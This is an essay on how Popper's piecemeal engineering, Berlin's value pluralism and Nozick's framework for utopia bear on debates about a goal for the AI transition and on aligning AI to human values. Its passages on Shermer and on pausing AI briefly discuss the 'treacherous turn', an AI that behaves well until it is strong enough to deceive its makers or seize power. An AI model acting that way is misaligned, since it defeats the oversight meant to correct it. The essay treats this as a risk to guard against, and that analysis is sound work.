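# Popper, Berlin and Nozick in the debate over a goal for the AI transition

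## What Popper, Berlin and Nozick argued

Karl Popper (1902–1994), Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997) and Robert Nozick (1938–2002) were philosophers who argued, on different grounds, against remaking society to fit one picture of the ideal. They were thinking of revolutions, states and communes, but some writers on artificial intelligence now cite them because of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. Whoever directs such AI might be able to reshape society within years, and the result might last. The usual term for this is "lock-in", a state in which one set of values or institutions becomes permanent or nearly so. Lock-in most concerns longtermists, who think improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, since a bad lock-in would spoil everything that came after it. One approach is to pick a particular future and steer for it. Another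 is to aim only for what the philosopher William MacAskill calls "viatopia", an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A third is to set no overall goal and deal with problems as they come.

### Popper

Popper began *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand, as fascism spread through Europe and took over his native Austria. He described the work as his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Chapter 9 opens with an argument that he considers dangerous because it sounds sensible. According to this argument, a rational act needs an aim, so political acts need a political aim, and partial aims make sense only as steps towards the final one. A rational politician must therefore settle what the ideal society looks like, at least in outline, and then plan the route to it before doing anything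 else. Popper calls this approach Utopian engineering, by which he means remaking a whole society to fit a blueprint of the ideal state.

Popper most directly attacks the attempt to settle on an ideal society in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address that he later included in *Conjectures and Refutations*. He argues that there is no scientific method for choosing between ends. Physics, for example, cannot determine whether a physicist should build a plough or an atomic bomb. Popper still thinks people can reason about ends, and takes himself to be doing so in the address, but he says argument cannot be relied on to bring people with different blueprints to the same one. Their disagreements will be somewhat like religious ones. A man with a plan for the whole of society cannot leave rival plans alone, because his own plan requires everyone to take part, so he must win his competitors over or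 crush them. Since the plan takes a long time to carry out, he must also suppress the second thoughts that people have along the way.

In chapter 9 Popper adds the practical problems a ruler would face in remaking a whole society. The project requires strong central rule by a few, which discourages criticism, so even a benevolent dictator rarely hears whether his measures work. The changes will inconvenience many people for years, and the planner has to ignore most of their complaints, including reasonable ones. He will probably die before the work is done, and if his successors want something else, the steps already taken may lead away from their goal. Popper says that avoiding these problems would require one absolute and unchanging ideal, a rational method for establishing once and for all what it is, and another for finding the best means to it. He thinks that even ardent Platonists would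 concede that there is no such method for finding the ideal.

Popper argues that even if everyone agreed on the goal, we would not know enough to plan a whole society, because such knowledge comes from experience and nobody has enough of it. The Utopian could fairly answer that we will never get the experience unless we try, and that we learn little about socialism in a country by testing it in one isolated village. Popper agrees about the village but denies that a realistic experiment has to involve all of society. A new tax, a new kind of life insurance or a penal reform is also an experiment, and it runs under normal conditions. He holds that we learn most by changing one institution at a time, because that is how we find out how it fits in with the others and how to adjust it. Mistakes also stay small enough to admit. They are harder to admit in a total plan, because after countless sacrifices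 people become attached to it and powerful interests depend on its success. Mechanical engineers do design entire factories on paper, but Popper says they can do this only because they draw on a long history of models, failures and small improvements.

Popper's alternative is piecemeal engineering, which means limited reforms aimed at definite evils, whose results can be checked and corrected. His examples include health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgeting against depressions and, in the 1947 address, a minimum income for everybody. The reformer looks for the greatest and most urgent evils and fights those first. One of Popper's reasons is that people agree about evils more easily than about ideals, since those who suffer can say so and others can hardly claim they would willingly change places with them. His other reason is moral. He holds that every generation has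 a claim not to be made unhappy where this is avoidable, so nobody may justify one generation's misery by the happiness of later ones, however many later ones there are. He says that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next, which sets him against longtermism as well as against the revolutionaries he was writing about.

Popper writes that the piecemeal reformer "may or may not have a blueprint of society before his mind" and may hope that mankind will one day reach an ideal state. In the address he repeats that he does not criticise political ideals as such, and he defends some very large ones, including an international police force. But he rules out using a distant ideal to decide what to do now, or asking people to suffer for it.

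Popper's argument from violence is incomplete, because utopians have to crush each other only if each needs the whole of society for his plan. Some might settle for part of it, a possibility Nozick takes up. Popper's argument from ignorance is stronger, but it depends on a condition he states almost in passing, that when a piecemeal reform goes wrong, the damage is not very great and readjustment is not very difficult. If a reform cannot be undone, working on one institution at a time loses much of its advantage.

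### Berlin

Popper's arguments leave open the possibility that a perfect society could exist even if we have no way to identify or build it, but Berlin ruled that possibility out. He made his case mainly in "Two Concepts of Liberty", his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, and "The Pursuit of the Ideal", a 1988 lecture. He argued against a set of assumptions he called monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* reduces them to three: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together into a single whole. Applied to ethics, these assumptions imply that we can at least conceive of a perfect society, in which people have found all the answers and live by them.

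Berlin's own view, value pluralism, is that there are many real human values, that they can conflict, and that no single value determines how the others rank. Liberty can conflict with equality or public order, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness, even when nobody has misunderstood the values involved. Berlin also held that values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. On this view, a loss of liberty and a gain in equality can't be converted into the same unit and compared, and no fixed rule always puts one of the two first.

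From this Berlin concluded that a society in which all real values were fully realised together is an incoherent idea, not just a hard one to achieve. A merciful judge, for example, gives an offender less punishment than justice requires. If mercy always matched what people deserved, at least one of the two values would have become something else. Berlin thought this held generally, so that ending the conflicts for good would mean abandoning the values that conflict. The final harmony therefore cannot justify what people suffer on the way to it, because it will never arrive. His practical advice is close to Popper's. The first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering, and beyond that one looks for compromises case by case and maintains what he called a "precarious equilibrium".

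Berlin denied that his pluralism was relativism, and used coffee to explain the difference. If you like it black and I like it white, we have nothing more to discuss, and a relativist treats human sacrifice in the same way. A pluralist thinks that values are objective, that some of them hold for all human beings, and that people can understand from the inside the values by which others live, even while rejecting the choices those others make. Berlin spoke of a "human horizon" around the forms of life that we can recognise as human, and of a shared moral core that condemns slavery or the Nazi gas chambers wherever they occur. The coffee example distinguishes the two views less well than he wanted because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Berlin points out, I can understand perfectly well that you like your coffee black. His belief in a common core separates him from the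 relativist, but he never made entirely clear what makes that core objective.

Berlin's claim that values are "incommensurable" can be read moderately or radically. On the moderate reading, no formula ranks liberty and security in general, but sensible people can still judge that security should give way in a particular case. On the radical reading, the two cannot be compared at all, so people can only choose between them without a reason that settles the choice, which Berlin sometimes called "plumping". He wrote passages that fit each reading. The moderate one is enough for his case against the perfect society and leaves room for reasoned politics, while the radical one comes close to giving up the distinction between his pluralism and relativism.

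Berlin was a liberal and thought pluralism supported liberalism. If many choices have no single right answer, then nobody can justify coercing people on the ground that they have chosen wrongly, and the freedom to choose becomes especially important. John Gray made the standard objection, which is that pluralism is true but undermines liberalism's claim to be valid everywhere. His objection has force, because if no value outranks the others in general, then liberty does not either, and a society that ranks order or piety above liberty has made a permissible choice. Berlin's argument also has a gap, since it assumes that making one's own choices is central to being a moral agent, which does not follow from pluralism.

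George Crowder first answered Gray by arguing that liberalism can be deduced from pluralism alone. He now holds that pluralism justifies liberalism only under the historical conditions of modernity. William Galston also defends a liberal pluralism, though many attempts to reconcile the two doctrines modify both to make them fit. Crowder's retreat suggests that Gray was at least half right. Pluralism removes one excuse for coercion, that the authorities know the one correct way to live. But the argument for a liberal state requires further premises about persons or about modern societies that the case against a perfect society can do without.

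### Nozick

Nozick took the word "utopia" more literally than the other two. In the preface to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he says that the structure of the minimal state, which only protects people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract, is precisely what can be saved from the utopian tradition. He argues for this claim in Part III, which grew out of a talk he gave in 1969.

Nozick asks us to imagine any world we would like to live in, with any inhabitants. Each inhabitant may stay or leave for a world that they imagine, whose inhabitants may do the same, and so on. He calls a world that everyone is free to leave an association, and one that some inhabitants may not leave an "east-berlin". He then asks which associations would be stable, and concludes that an association is stable if no smaller group of its members would each be better off in an association of their own.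 Economists will recognise this as the core of a game, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by going off alone.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the test. Living alone, Ann, Ben and Cal can each produce 2 units of whatever they value. Any two of them together can produce 6, and all three can produce 12. Ann imagines a world in which she is queen, takes 10 and leaves 1 each for the others. This kingdom is unstable because Ben and Cal would do better by leaving together and sharing 6. If the three instead split the 12 equally, the association is stable, because each would drop from 4 to 2 by leaving alone or to 3 by leaving as part of a pair that shares equally. A split of 5, 4 and 3 would also be stable, so the shares don't have to be equal. But Ann can't keep more than 6 in any stable association, because Ben and Cal can produce 6 without her, and the same limit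 applies to each of them.

Nozick went further than the cap, suggesting that rival associations would bid for each member until everybody received exactly what he or she contributed. He admitted that his argument for this was only intuitive, and it doesn't hold in the example, where each of the three members adds 6 but there are only 12 units to share. The result needs something closer to the large competitive market that he had in mind as a comparison. He also ruled out imagining people who want above all to live in your world, or giving them a past that you know will make them want it, since otherwise a kingdom of contented slaves would pass the test.

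In the real world nobody can create a society at will, so Nozick turns to communities that people can found, join and leave. His main reason for wanting many of them is that people differ. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he lists three dozen individuals, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Casey Stengel and Emma Goldman, adds the reader and the reader's parents, and asks what single society would be best for all of them, and whether it would have marriage, private property, religion or adventure. He finds the idea of one best set of answers incredible. His second reason, which resembles Berlin's thinking, is that people can't have all goods at once and won't agree on the trade-offs, so communities offering different mixtures will suit them better than any one mixture.

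Nozick's argument from complexity is for readers who are still unconvinced. He supposes, though he thinks it false, that one kind of society is best for everyone, and asks how we would find it. A design device is a procedure in which people think out the best society and then build it. A filter device starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. Given how complicated people and their relations are, Nozick thinks it enormously unlikely that anyone could design the right answer, and he asks us to picture cavemen trying to work out the best possible society for all time. Filters need less knowledge, because people can reject what fails without being able to describe in advance what will succeed. In the filter he proposes, people try out communities and leave the ones they dislike. Designers still have a part, since someone has to think up the communities, and a later generation can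 revive a pattern that an earlier one gave up. But he says that people have to live in the communities, and that simulating them on a computer is not enough.

Nozick calls the result meta-utopia, a framework in which people freely form, join and leave communities, and no community may impose its ideal on others. The communities need not be libertarian even though the framework is, and *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), the Fraser Institute's summary of the chapter, quotes his remark that perhaps none of them would choose to be. Communes and strict religious settlements are allowed as long as their members are free to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick wrote a short essay in 1978 that treated the Israeli kibbutz as a natural test of how many people want socialism when they are free to choose, and noted that about six per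 cent of Israeli adults had chosen kibbutz life.

Nozick then equates this framework with the minimal state. He wanted his argument for this to be independent of the theory of rights in the earlier parts of the book, so that a reader who rejected that theory could still accept the minimal state. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, finds three arguments in the chapter and thinks that none of them justifies the minimal state without the theory of rights.

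One argument for the minimal state is that it is inspiring because it lets utopias flourish. Bader answers that it will inspire people who already value free choice or variety, and that more extensive states also leave room for experiments. Another argument is that the minimal state is common ground, because it is the most extensive state compatible with every utopia that people might want to live in. Bader accepts a version of this. The common ground even includes "imperialists", who want to force their ideal on everyone, because they too can have their own community and lack only the power to conscript others. But the argument sets an upper limit on the state and no lower one, so it does not exclude having no state at all. It also yields no theory of property. And if the test is only whether people are content with the community they are in, one could pass it by brainwashing or killing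 the discontented.

The remaining argument is that the framework is the best means of finding or approaching utopia. Bader replies that this depends on the facts. Moving between communities takes money and effort, and people may stay in a place they dislike because they cannot afford to leave. A state that did more than the minimum, for instance by subsidising moves, might bring more people closer to the life they want. Bader also notices a direct conflict with the rest of the book. Under Nozick's theory of rights, a community may hold a member to a contract to stay, but the utopia argument requires that anyone whose wishes have changed can leave. Bader charitably concludes that Part III lends some support to a minimal state already justified by rights but cannot justify one by itself. That seems correct, and it leaves the case for many communities stronger than the case for the minimal state.

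### Where they part

Popper, Berlin and Nozick all distrust planners who have a complete picture of the ideal society, but for different reasons. If social science could predict the effects of any reform, Popper's argument from ignorance would no longer apply. His argument from conflict would still hold, because knowing how to reach a goal does not settle which goal to choose. Nozick would lose much of his case for filtering possible societies rather than designing one, but his point that people differ would stand. Berlin's argument would be unaffected, because it rests on the nature of value rather than on ignorance.

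If everyone instead came to want the same ideal and kept wanting it, Popper's rival utopians would have nothing to fight over. Nozick's framework would contain only copies of one community, and he would not object, because everyone had chosen it. Berlin would still say that something of real worth was missing.

Nozick has a further argument, from the earlier parts of his book. He holds that individuals have rights that nobody may override for a social good, however large, so it would be wrong to force even a blueprint known to be correct on a single dissenter. Popper closes his 1947 address with a similar demand, that everyone should have the right to arrange his own life as far as this is compatible with the equal rights of others, but he does not develop it.

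They also differ in how far they accept an overall goal. Popper allows a reformer to hold one as long as it does not determine policy. Berlin objects to ideals only when someone claims that one of them is complete. Nozick proposes a goal, the framework itself, and he thinks that most of it must be in place before any particular utopia can last.

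## Popper and whether the AI transition needs an overall goal

### The charge of violence

Some critics of longtermism have used Popper's 1947 address to argue against it. Strong longtermists hold that the most important thing about an action today is its effect on the very long run. The future they hope for often includes superintelligence, enormous wealth and trillions of happy people. Someone who judges actions by whether they bring that future closer looks a lot like Popper's Utopian engineer.

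Vaden Masrani draws explicitly on Popper in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2020), which opens with Popper's warning against neglecting people who are suffering now for the sake of a beautiful dream. The essay responds to a draft paper by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, and its main concern is the arithmetic of expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one donation will certainly save 1,000 people from malaria, while another has a one-in-a-billion chance of securing a future for a million billion people. The second donation is worth a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the first, and anyone can get a different answer by changing the guesses. In *Against Longtermism* (2020), the version on the author's own site, Masrani warns that such reasoning can "squash funding for any charitable cause whatsoever". Longtermism grew up within effective altruism, a movement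 that tries to do the most good with limited money. The effective altruists who pay for malaria prevention and cash transfers are doing roughly what Popper recommended.

The warning about utopias does not depend on the objection to the arithmetic. *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism* (Freitas-Groff, 2020) accepted the warning but rejected the objection. A commenter on *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* drew a milder lesson, "beware naive longtermism", modelled on the usual advice about naive utilitarianism.

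Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who once worked at longtermist institutions, makes the harsher charge that longtermism could lead to violence. The subheading of Torres's *Longtermism poses a real threat to humanity* warns that MacAskill's utopian visions "may end in violent upheaval". In an interview for Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*, Torres argues that true believers could use the immense value of the future to justify extreme measures, and compares longtermism with movements such as the Taiping rebellion. Torres recommends "piecemeal change" in the interview but does not mention Popper, so the argument resembles Popper's without drawing on it. Anders Sandberg, a longtermist interviewed alongside Torres, replies that he has never met a longtermist who condones violence, and that the search for justice also led to the Gulags, which is no reason to abandon justice. *Response to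 Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* also objects that Torres misrepresents the view.

Torres's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. By Torres's account, Yudkowsky wants states to be willing to bomb data centres in countries that defy a ban, even at the risk of nuclear war, because a war might kill five billion people but would leave three billion to carry on. But anyone certain that AI would otherwise kill all eight billion people now alive could accept that risk for their sake alone, without considering future people. Yudkowsky also isn't trying to impose a blueprint, so Popper's argument about rival utopians does not apply.

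The charge is stronger when the danger is small. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, which would justify some expensive precautions but hardly a war. Someone who also counts trillions of possible descendants can conclude that even a war is justified. Popper ruled out this reasoning when he said that nobody may sacrifice one generation for the sake of later ones.

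In *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice* (2024), Martin Sand, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defends technological utopias against Popper, who he argues confused utopianism with the totalitarian movements he had lived through. Many utopian writers wanted readers to notice that familiar arrangements could change, and never meant anyone to carry out their utopias. Those who do want to realise their visions mostly lobby, build networks and do research, as advocates of any technology do. Sand concedes that the visions are elitist, because a few influential people choose the direction for everyone else. This elitism matters more for AI than for a novel, since some of those people run the companies that build AI.

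Sand also doubts that Popper can separate piecemeal from utopian engineering. Conscription is an ordinary policy, yet it affects every citizen of a certain age and severely restricts their liberty. Popper wrote in *The Poverty of Historicism* that the difference lies less in scale than in "caution and preparedness for unavoidable surprises". But the founders of liberal France and the United States were not cautious, and Sand thinks caution is practical only for societies that are already secure, since an invasion or a pandemic may require drastic action.

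Sand is right that the size of a reform cannot determine whether it is Utopian. But a government that takes drastic action against a pandemic is fighting a definite evil and needs no picture of the ideal society. The crisis argument therefore supports bold action but not Utopian engineering. Sand is also surprisingly unworried about lock-in. He contrasts the film *Wall-E*, where people are too comfortable to want change, with *Brave New World*, where the state prevents it, and finds only the latter clearly bad. He would let people strive for a perfect society as long as its institutions left room for freedom and creativity, but with AI it is unclear whether they would.

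### Improvement in small steps

Michael Shermer argued for gradual improvement in an essay on AI for the magazine Skeptic in July 2024. He rejects predictions of both doom and paradise in favor of "protopianism", the view that society should improve step by step without aiming at an ideal end-state. He takes the word "protopia" from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks each year tends to be very slightly better than the last. Shermer's example is the car, which since the 1950s has acquired seat belts, air bags, catalytic converters and automatic braking without anybody planning the perfect vehicle. Kelly adds that a new tool increases our power to do both harm and good, but also gives us a choice we did not have before, which he counts as a small net gain.

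Shermer never mentions Popper, but his advice is close to Popper's. It depends on there being enough time, because he expects people to notice an AI developing dangerous motives and reprogram it before they lose control. He says that even the "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when an apparently cooperative AI turns against people, will come with road signs. But Bostrom's point was that an AI too weak to win would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough. If so, we can learn little about its motives from its good behaviour. The car is a poor guide here because engineers could study thousands of crashes, none of which ended driving altogether.

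Shermer ends with the physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper's theory of knowledge. In the passage Shermer quotes from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch says that whatever the laws of nature do not forbid is "achievable, given the right knowledge". This claim is about what knowledge makes possible, not about whether a government should proceed by small reforms, and a Utopian engineer could agree with it.

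Arguments about AI often draw on Popper's theory of knowledge as well. He held that nobody can scientifically predict what people will later discover, and so nobody can predict the course of history. He also held that a theory is not scientific if no observation could refute it. Ben Chugg's *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, a companion to Masrani's essay, refers to this second point in its title. Both points are reasons to distrust forecasts about AI, but they are separate from Popper's politics. A person could dismiss every forecast and still want society to have a goal, or trust the forecasts and prefer small reforms. Distrust of forecasts also damages Shermer's case, because "there will be time to correct it" is itself a forecast.

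### MacAskill's viatopia

MacAskill thinks small steps are not enough. In *Viatopia*, an essay published in January 2026 through Forethought, the research nonprofit where he works, he begins by complaining that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described what should come after it. Without a positive vision, he says, we will get whatever markets and geopolitical rivalry produce, and we have little reason to expect that outcome to be nearly as good as it could be.

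MacAskill does not want a utopia either. Past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants to say the same of ours. His alternative, viatopia, is a good intermediate state for society to reach before it chooses a final destination. A teenager with no career in mind can still see that an education will help, and lost travellers can climb to higher ground before they know where to go. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", which he and Toby Ord proposed earlier. It is a stable period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what a flourishing society would be.

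MacAskill borrows the idea of primary goods from the philosopher John Rawls, who meant things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that would help a society whatever future its members were aiming for:

- material abundance
- advanced science and technology
- enough cooperation to prevent wars and other contests that destroy more than anyone wins
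- the means to benefit from trade
- a very small risk of catastrophe

He adds conditions that help a society steer. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange debate so that better arguments win over time. It should also make decisions in ways that help people realise what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

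The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, precisely defines a viatopia in a note as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer, so only one possible future in 10,000, weighted by probability, would be better. If that outcome is worth 100 units, a society with a 60% chance of reaching 90 and a 40% chance of reaching 0 has an expected value of 54 and is a viatopia, while a society certain to reach 45 is not. MacAskill offers other definitions for people who think value cannot be measured in this way.

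His objection to Popper is brief. He treats protopianism and piecemeal engineering as two names for the same approach, solving the most urgent near-term problems one by one without any big-picture view of where society should go. He compares it to always walking uphill, even if the highest hill lies across a valley. He says that many huge problems will arrive at once during the transition to superintelligence, and that we will need some way to rank them. For example, we will have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. He thinks protopianism either gives no answer or encourages us to pursue short-term gains.

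This reading of Popper is too hasty, because his rule of fighting the most urgent evils first is itself a way to rank problems. According to the summary of MacAskill's 2026 interview with Wiblin, protopianism "risks missing existential-level threats". But if superintelligence might kill people alive today, Popper's rule ranks that danger near the top without appealing to the far future.

But the rule has two weaknesses. First, Popper liked it partly because sufferers can speak for themselves. Patients with incurable diseases can do so now, but the victims of a future AI disaster don't yet know who they are, so a reformer who listens for complaints will tend to favour speed. Second, the rule gives little guidance on harms that fall almost entirely on later generations. If the first countries to reach other planets kept them forever, and everyone now alive was content with that, Popper's reformer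 would have no urgent evil to fight, so MacAskill's objection succeeds in this case.

Viatopia is not obviously better at ranking, though. MacAskill's list includes both material abundance and low catastrophic risk, and his own example is a choice between them. The formal definition would settle that choice if someone could calculate the expected value of each policy, but nobody can. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* pointed out that protopians would pursue the same primary goods, and asked for examples where the two approaches lead to different actions. The replies addressed a different part of the comment. Another reader, commenting on the version in Forethought's newsletter, said that expecting "us" to reach a useful consensus is itself utopian, which is close to what Popper said about rival ideals. MacAskill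 can answer that people disagree much less about avoiding war than about the ideal society. That answer works less well for "better arguments win", since people who disagree about values also disagree about which arguments are better.

### Errors that nobody can correct

Popper assumed that when a reform went wrong, the damage would be limited and fairly easy to repair. That may not be true of AI. Suppose a society develops AI in 20 steps, each with a 2% chance of an irreversible mistake. Its chance of avoiding such a mistake throughout is about 67% (0.98^20). If people learn enough from each step to halve the risk of the next, that chance rises to about 96%. Trial and error can therefore work even when some mistakes are irreversible, provided that the early trials are fairly safe and people learn something from them about the later ones.

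MacAskill relies on this kind of learning himself. In the interview, which 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, he welcomes signs that AI will not leap to superintelligence within weeks, because a slower rise gives "more opportunity for learning by trial and error". Researchers can study one generation of systems to learn how to align the next, and governments have some time to regulate. But he also cites work by his colleague Tom Davidson and others, whose best guess is that once AI automates AI research, five years of progress might happen in one, with perhaps a 10–20% chance of a much larger leap. He would slow down or pause at roughly the point when AI automates AI research, when researchers could study the systems just before the most dangerous ones and use AI to help them. He opposes a halt to new training runs now, partly because it would let less careful developers catch up.

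A pause of that kind is effectively piecemeal engineering. It targets a specific evil and allows time to check results, without requiring any view of the ideal society. Its weakness is that lessons from one system may not apply to the next. If a weaker system cannot deceive its makers or seize power, a hundred safe trials with it may provide little evidence about the safety of a successor that can do both. More time would help only if researchers could find evidence of the danger before the danger itself appeared.

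One could amend Popper's rule to put first any harm that destroys our ability to correct later mistakes, such as extinction or permanent dictatorship. Putting all irreversible evils first would not settle how fast the AI transition should go, because every death is irreversible, including deaths from disease that faster progress might have prevented. The narrower rule comes close to MacAskill's wish to keep many futures possible, and a follower of Popper could accept it as a way to rank evils. It would still need institutions that correct mistakes, and most viatopian writing is vague about those institutions.

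### Liberalism as the alternative

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think that we already have those institutions. In *Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, they argue that markets and democracy are the best way to navigate the far future, including one with advanced AI and space colonies. They cite Popper only in a footnote, but for a point that is central to his politics. Democracies can remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies, and losers accept defeat because they may win next time. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, which they can do without knowing the best policy in advance.

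Goldstein and Salib argue that correcting errors will matter more in future, because a wider range of possible outcomes makes it harder to choose well at the start, and a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad policy in place that whole time.

That shows why we should want democracy to survive, but not that it will. They answer that a permanent lock-in requires one institution with unchallenged military and economic dominance, which has never existed, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights are there to prevent one. They see no obvious path from AI developed in liberal democracies to such an institution. History is weaker evidence here than they suggest, because every past ruler needed soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and AI might replace both. Elections also cannot reverse an extinction, and they are slow. If five years of AI progress happened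 in one year, a government would see more of it in that year than it normally would in a four-year term.

Goldstein and Salib test viatopia with a hypothetical choice between two plans. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. This plan has a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the physically possible maximum. The other, liberal plan keeps markets and democracy and is certain to reach 45%. The coup has an expected value of just 10% (0.2 × 50%), but it is the only plan with any chance of reaching a formal viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which plan a viatopian should choose, or whether the answer would change if the liberal plan guaranteed 15% instead.

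The example shows a real danger in using a threshold as a target. Someone who wanted only to maximise the chance of reaching 50% would back the coup. But MacAskill's definition classifies societies by expected value and does not require anyone to maximise the chance of crossing the threshold. The liberal plan has a much higher expected value than the coup. The 10% figure assumes that a failed coup would be worth nothing, but the society left after a failure would have to be worth almost 44% of the maximum for the coup to match the liberal plan.

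The example also uses a different benchmark from MacAskill's, which is the 99.99th percentile of likely futures and may fall well short of what physics allows. If that outcome were worth 80% of the physical maximum, the threshold for viatopia would be 40% and the liberal society would exceed it. He also allows for the view that a benevolent dictator's future cannot be near-best because of how it came about. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which predates the paper and so is not a reply to it, he strongly favours spreading power widely because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and few equals to challenge them.

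The remaining disagreement is over whether to have a target at all. Goldstein and Salib would keep liberal institutions even if those institutions achieved only 10% of what is possible, as long as no others would do better. They object to the long reflection because even 3% annual growth would make the economy about 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to think for that long before such changes would have to block growth. They also argue that reflection within ordinary politics began long ago, and that if an AI does the reflecting, people must either obey its verdict, which is illiberal, or remain free to ignore it. MacAskill had already noted that the reflection might not take much calendar time with superintelligent help.

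Goldstein and Salib can't leave everything open to revision either. AIs are cheap to copy, so if each AI had one vote, whoever bought the most computing power would win elections. They suggest capping AIs' share of the vote or limiting their reproduction, and they think many such rules would need constitutional protection from ordinary majorities. MacAskill compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. Both proposals entrench some rules to keep other decisions reversible. If a cap on AI votes later proved unjust to the AIs, or too generous to their owners, voters would need more than an ordinary majority to change it.

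## Berlin and whether AI can be aligned to one set of values

Berlin's work bears on a narrower part of the AI debate than Popper's, the problem of alignment. Aligning an AI system means making it act in accordance with human values, which requires deciding which values those are and what the system should do when they conflict. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin wrote that where people agree on ends, the only questions left concern means, and "experts or machines" can settle those. He thought that people who believed in some world-transforming event, such as the final triumph of reason, had to assume that all moral and political problems could become technical ones. Someone who hopes to give an AI the right values once and leave the rest to optimisation makes a similar assumption.

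### Who uses the argument

Some writers reach conclusions like Berlin's without naming him. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, published in Noema, Nathan Gardels argues that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples, so no universal model can fit them. He contrasts Silicon Valley's libertarianism with China, where the internet regulator wants generated content to embody "core socialist values". He also quotes Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, who worries that American models are shaping other cultures. Gardels writes of "incommensurate" sensibilities, but he is mostly concerned with conflicts between societies. If each society trained its own model, much of that problem would go away, but Berlin's would remain because a French model would still have to weigh liberty against security.

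The LessWrong post *Value Pluralism and AI* names Berlin only in a closing reading list. It proposes that international law require every AI and its owner to adopt a document on basic values, including survival, knowledge, beauty and love. It does not explain what an AI should do when two of these values conflict.

Allan McCay's Effective Altruism Forum post *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* introduces a 2025 article in the journal AI & Society. McCay argues that choices between very different kinds of value could slow the automation of legal work, and that an AI unable to handle them rationally would be only "super-ish" intelligent. The post does not mention Berlin. A follow-up, *An incommensurability benchmark*, credits the late Australian judge and philosopher David Hodgson with inspiring the article.

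Berlin appears more often in research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to build AI that serves people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) lists him with Tocqueville and Rawls among theorists who praised political pluralism, but its proposals don't depend on him. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) uses him slightly more, citing him in defence of keeping several measures of fairness that conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group qualify for a loan, and 30 of 100 from another. Lending to exactly those who qualify treats qualified people equally but gives the two groups different approval rates. The lender can't equalise those rates without refusing qualified people or accepting unqualified ones. This conflict follows from arithmetic, to which Berlin adds the idea that both measures may track something valuable.

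Austin Spizzirri relies on Berlin the most, in *The Specification Trap* (2025). Spizzirri argues that no fixed statement of human values can keep an increasingly capable AI aligned, and gives value pluralism as one of three reasons. The others are that facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, and that an AI will change the world in ways that make the original statement of values fit badly.

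### Options that cannot be ranked

Spizzirri applies Berlin's view to utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome so that an agent can pursue the outcome with the highest number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a utility function must rank or tie every pair of outcomes. Spizzirri argues that if Berlin is right that liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, no consistent utility function can completely represent human values.

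*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this could happen. A woman can stay in a democracy where she risks severe poverty (option A) or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom (option B). She has thought hard about it and finds neither better. She would prefer staying with an extra $100 a year (option A+) to A. If A and B were tied, she would also have to prefer A+ to B, just as adding a gram to one side of a balanced scale tips it. But $100 does not settle a choice between freedom and security. She still finds neither A+ nor B better, so A and B are not tied.

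No numbers fit all three judgments. Since neither A nor B is better, a utility function has to give them the same number, say 10. A+ must then get more than 10, which puts it above B. Philosophers call this the small improvement test, and they call options like A and B incommensurable. Kangyu Wang uses the test in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) without relying on Berlin, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang.

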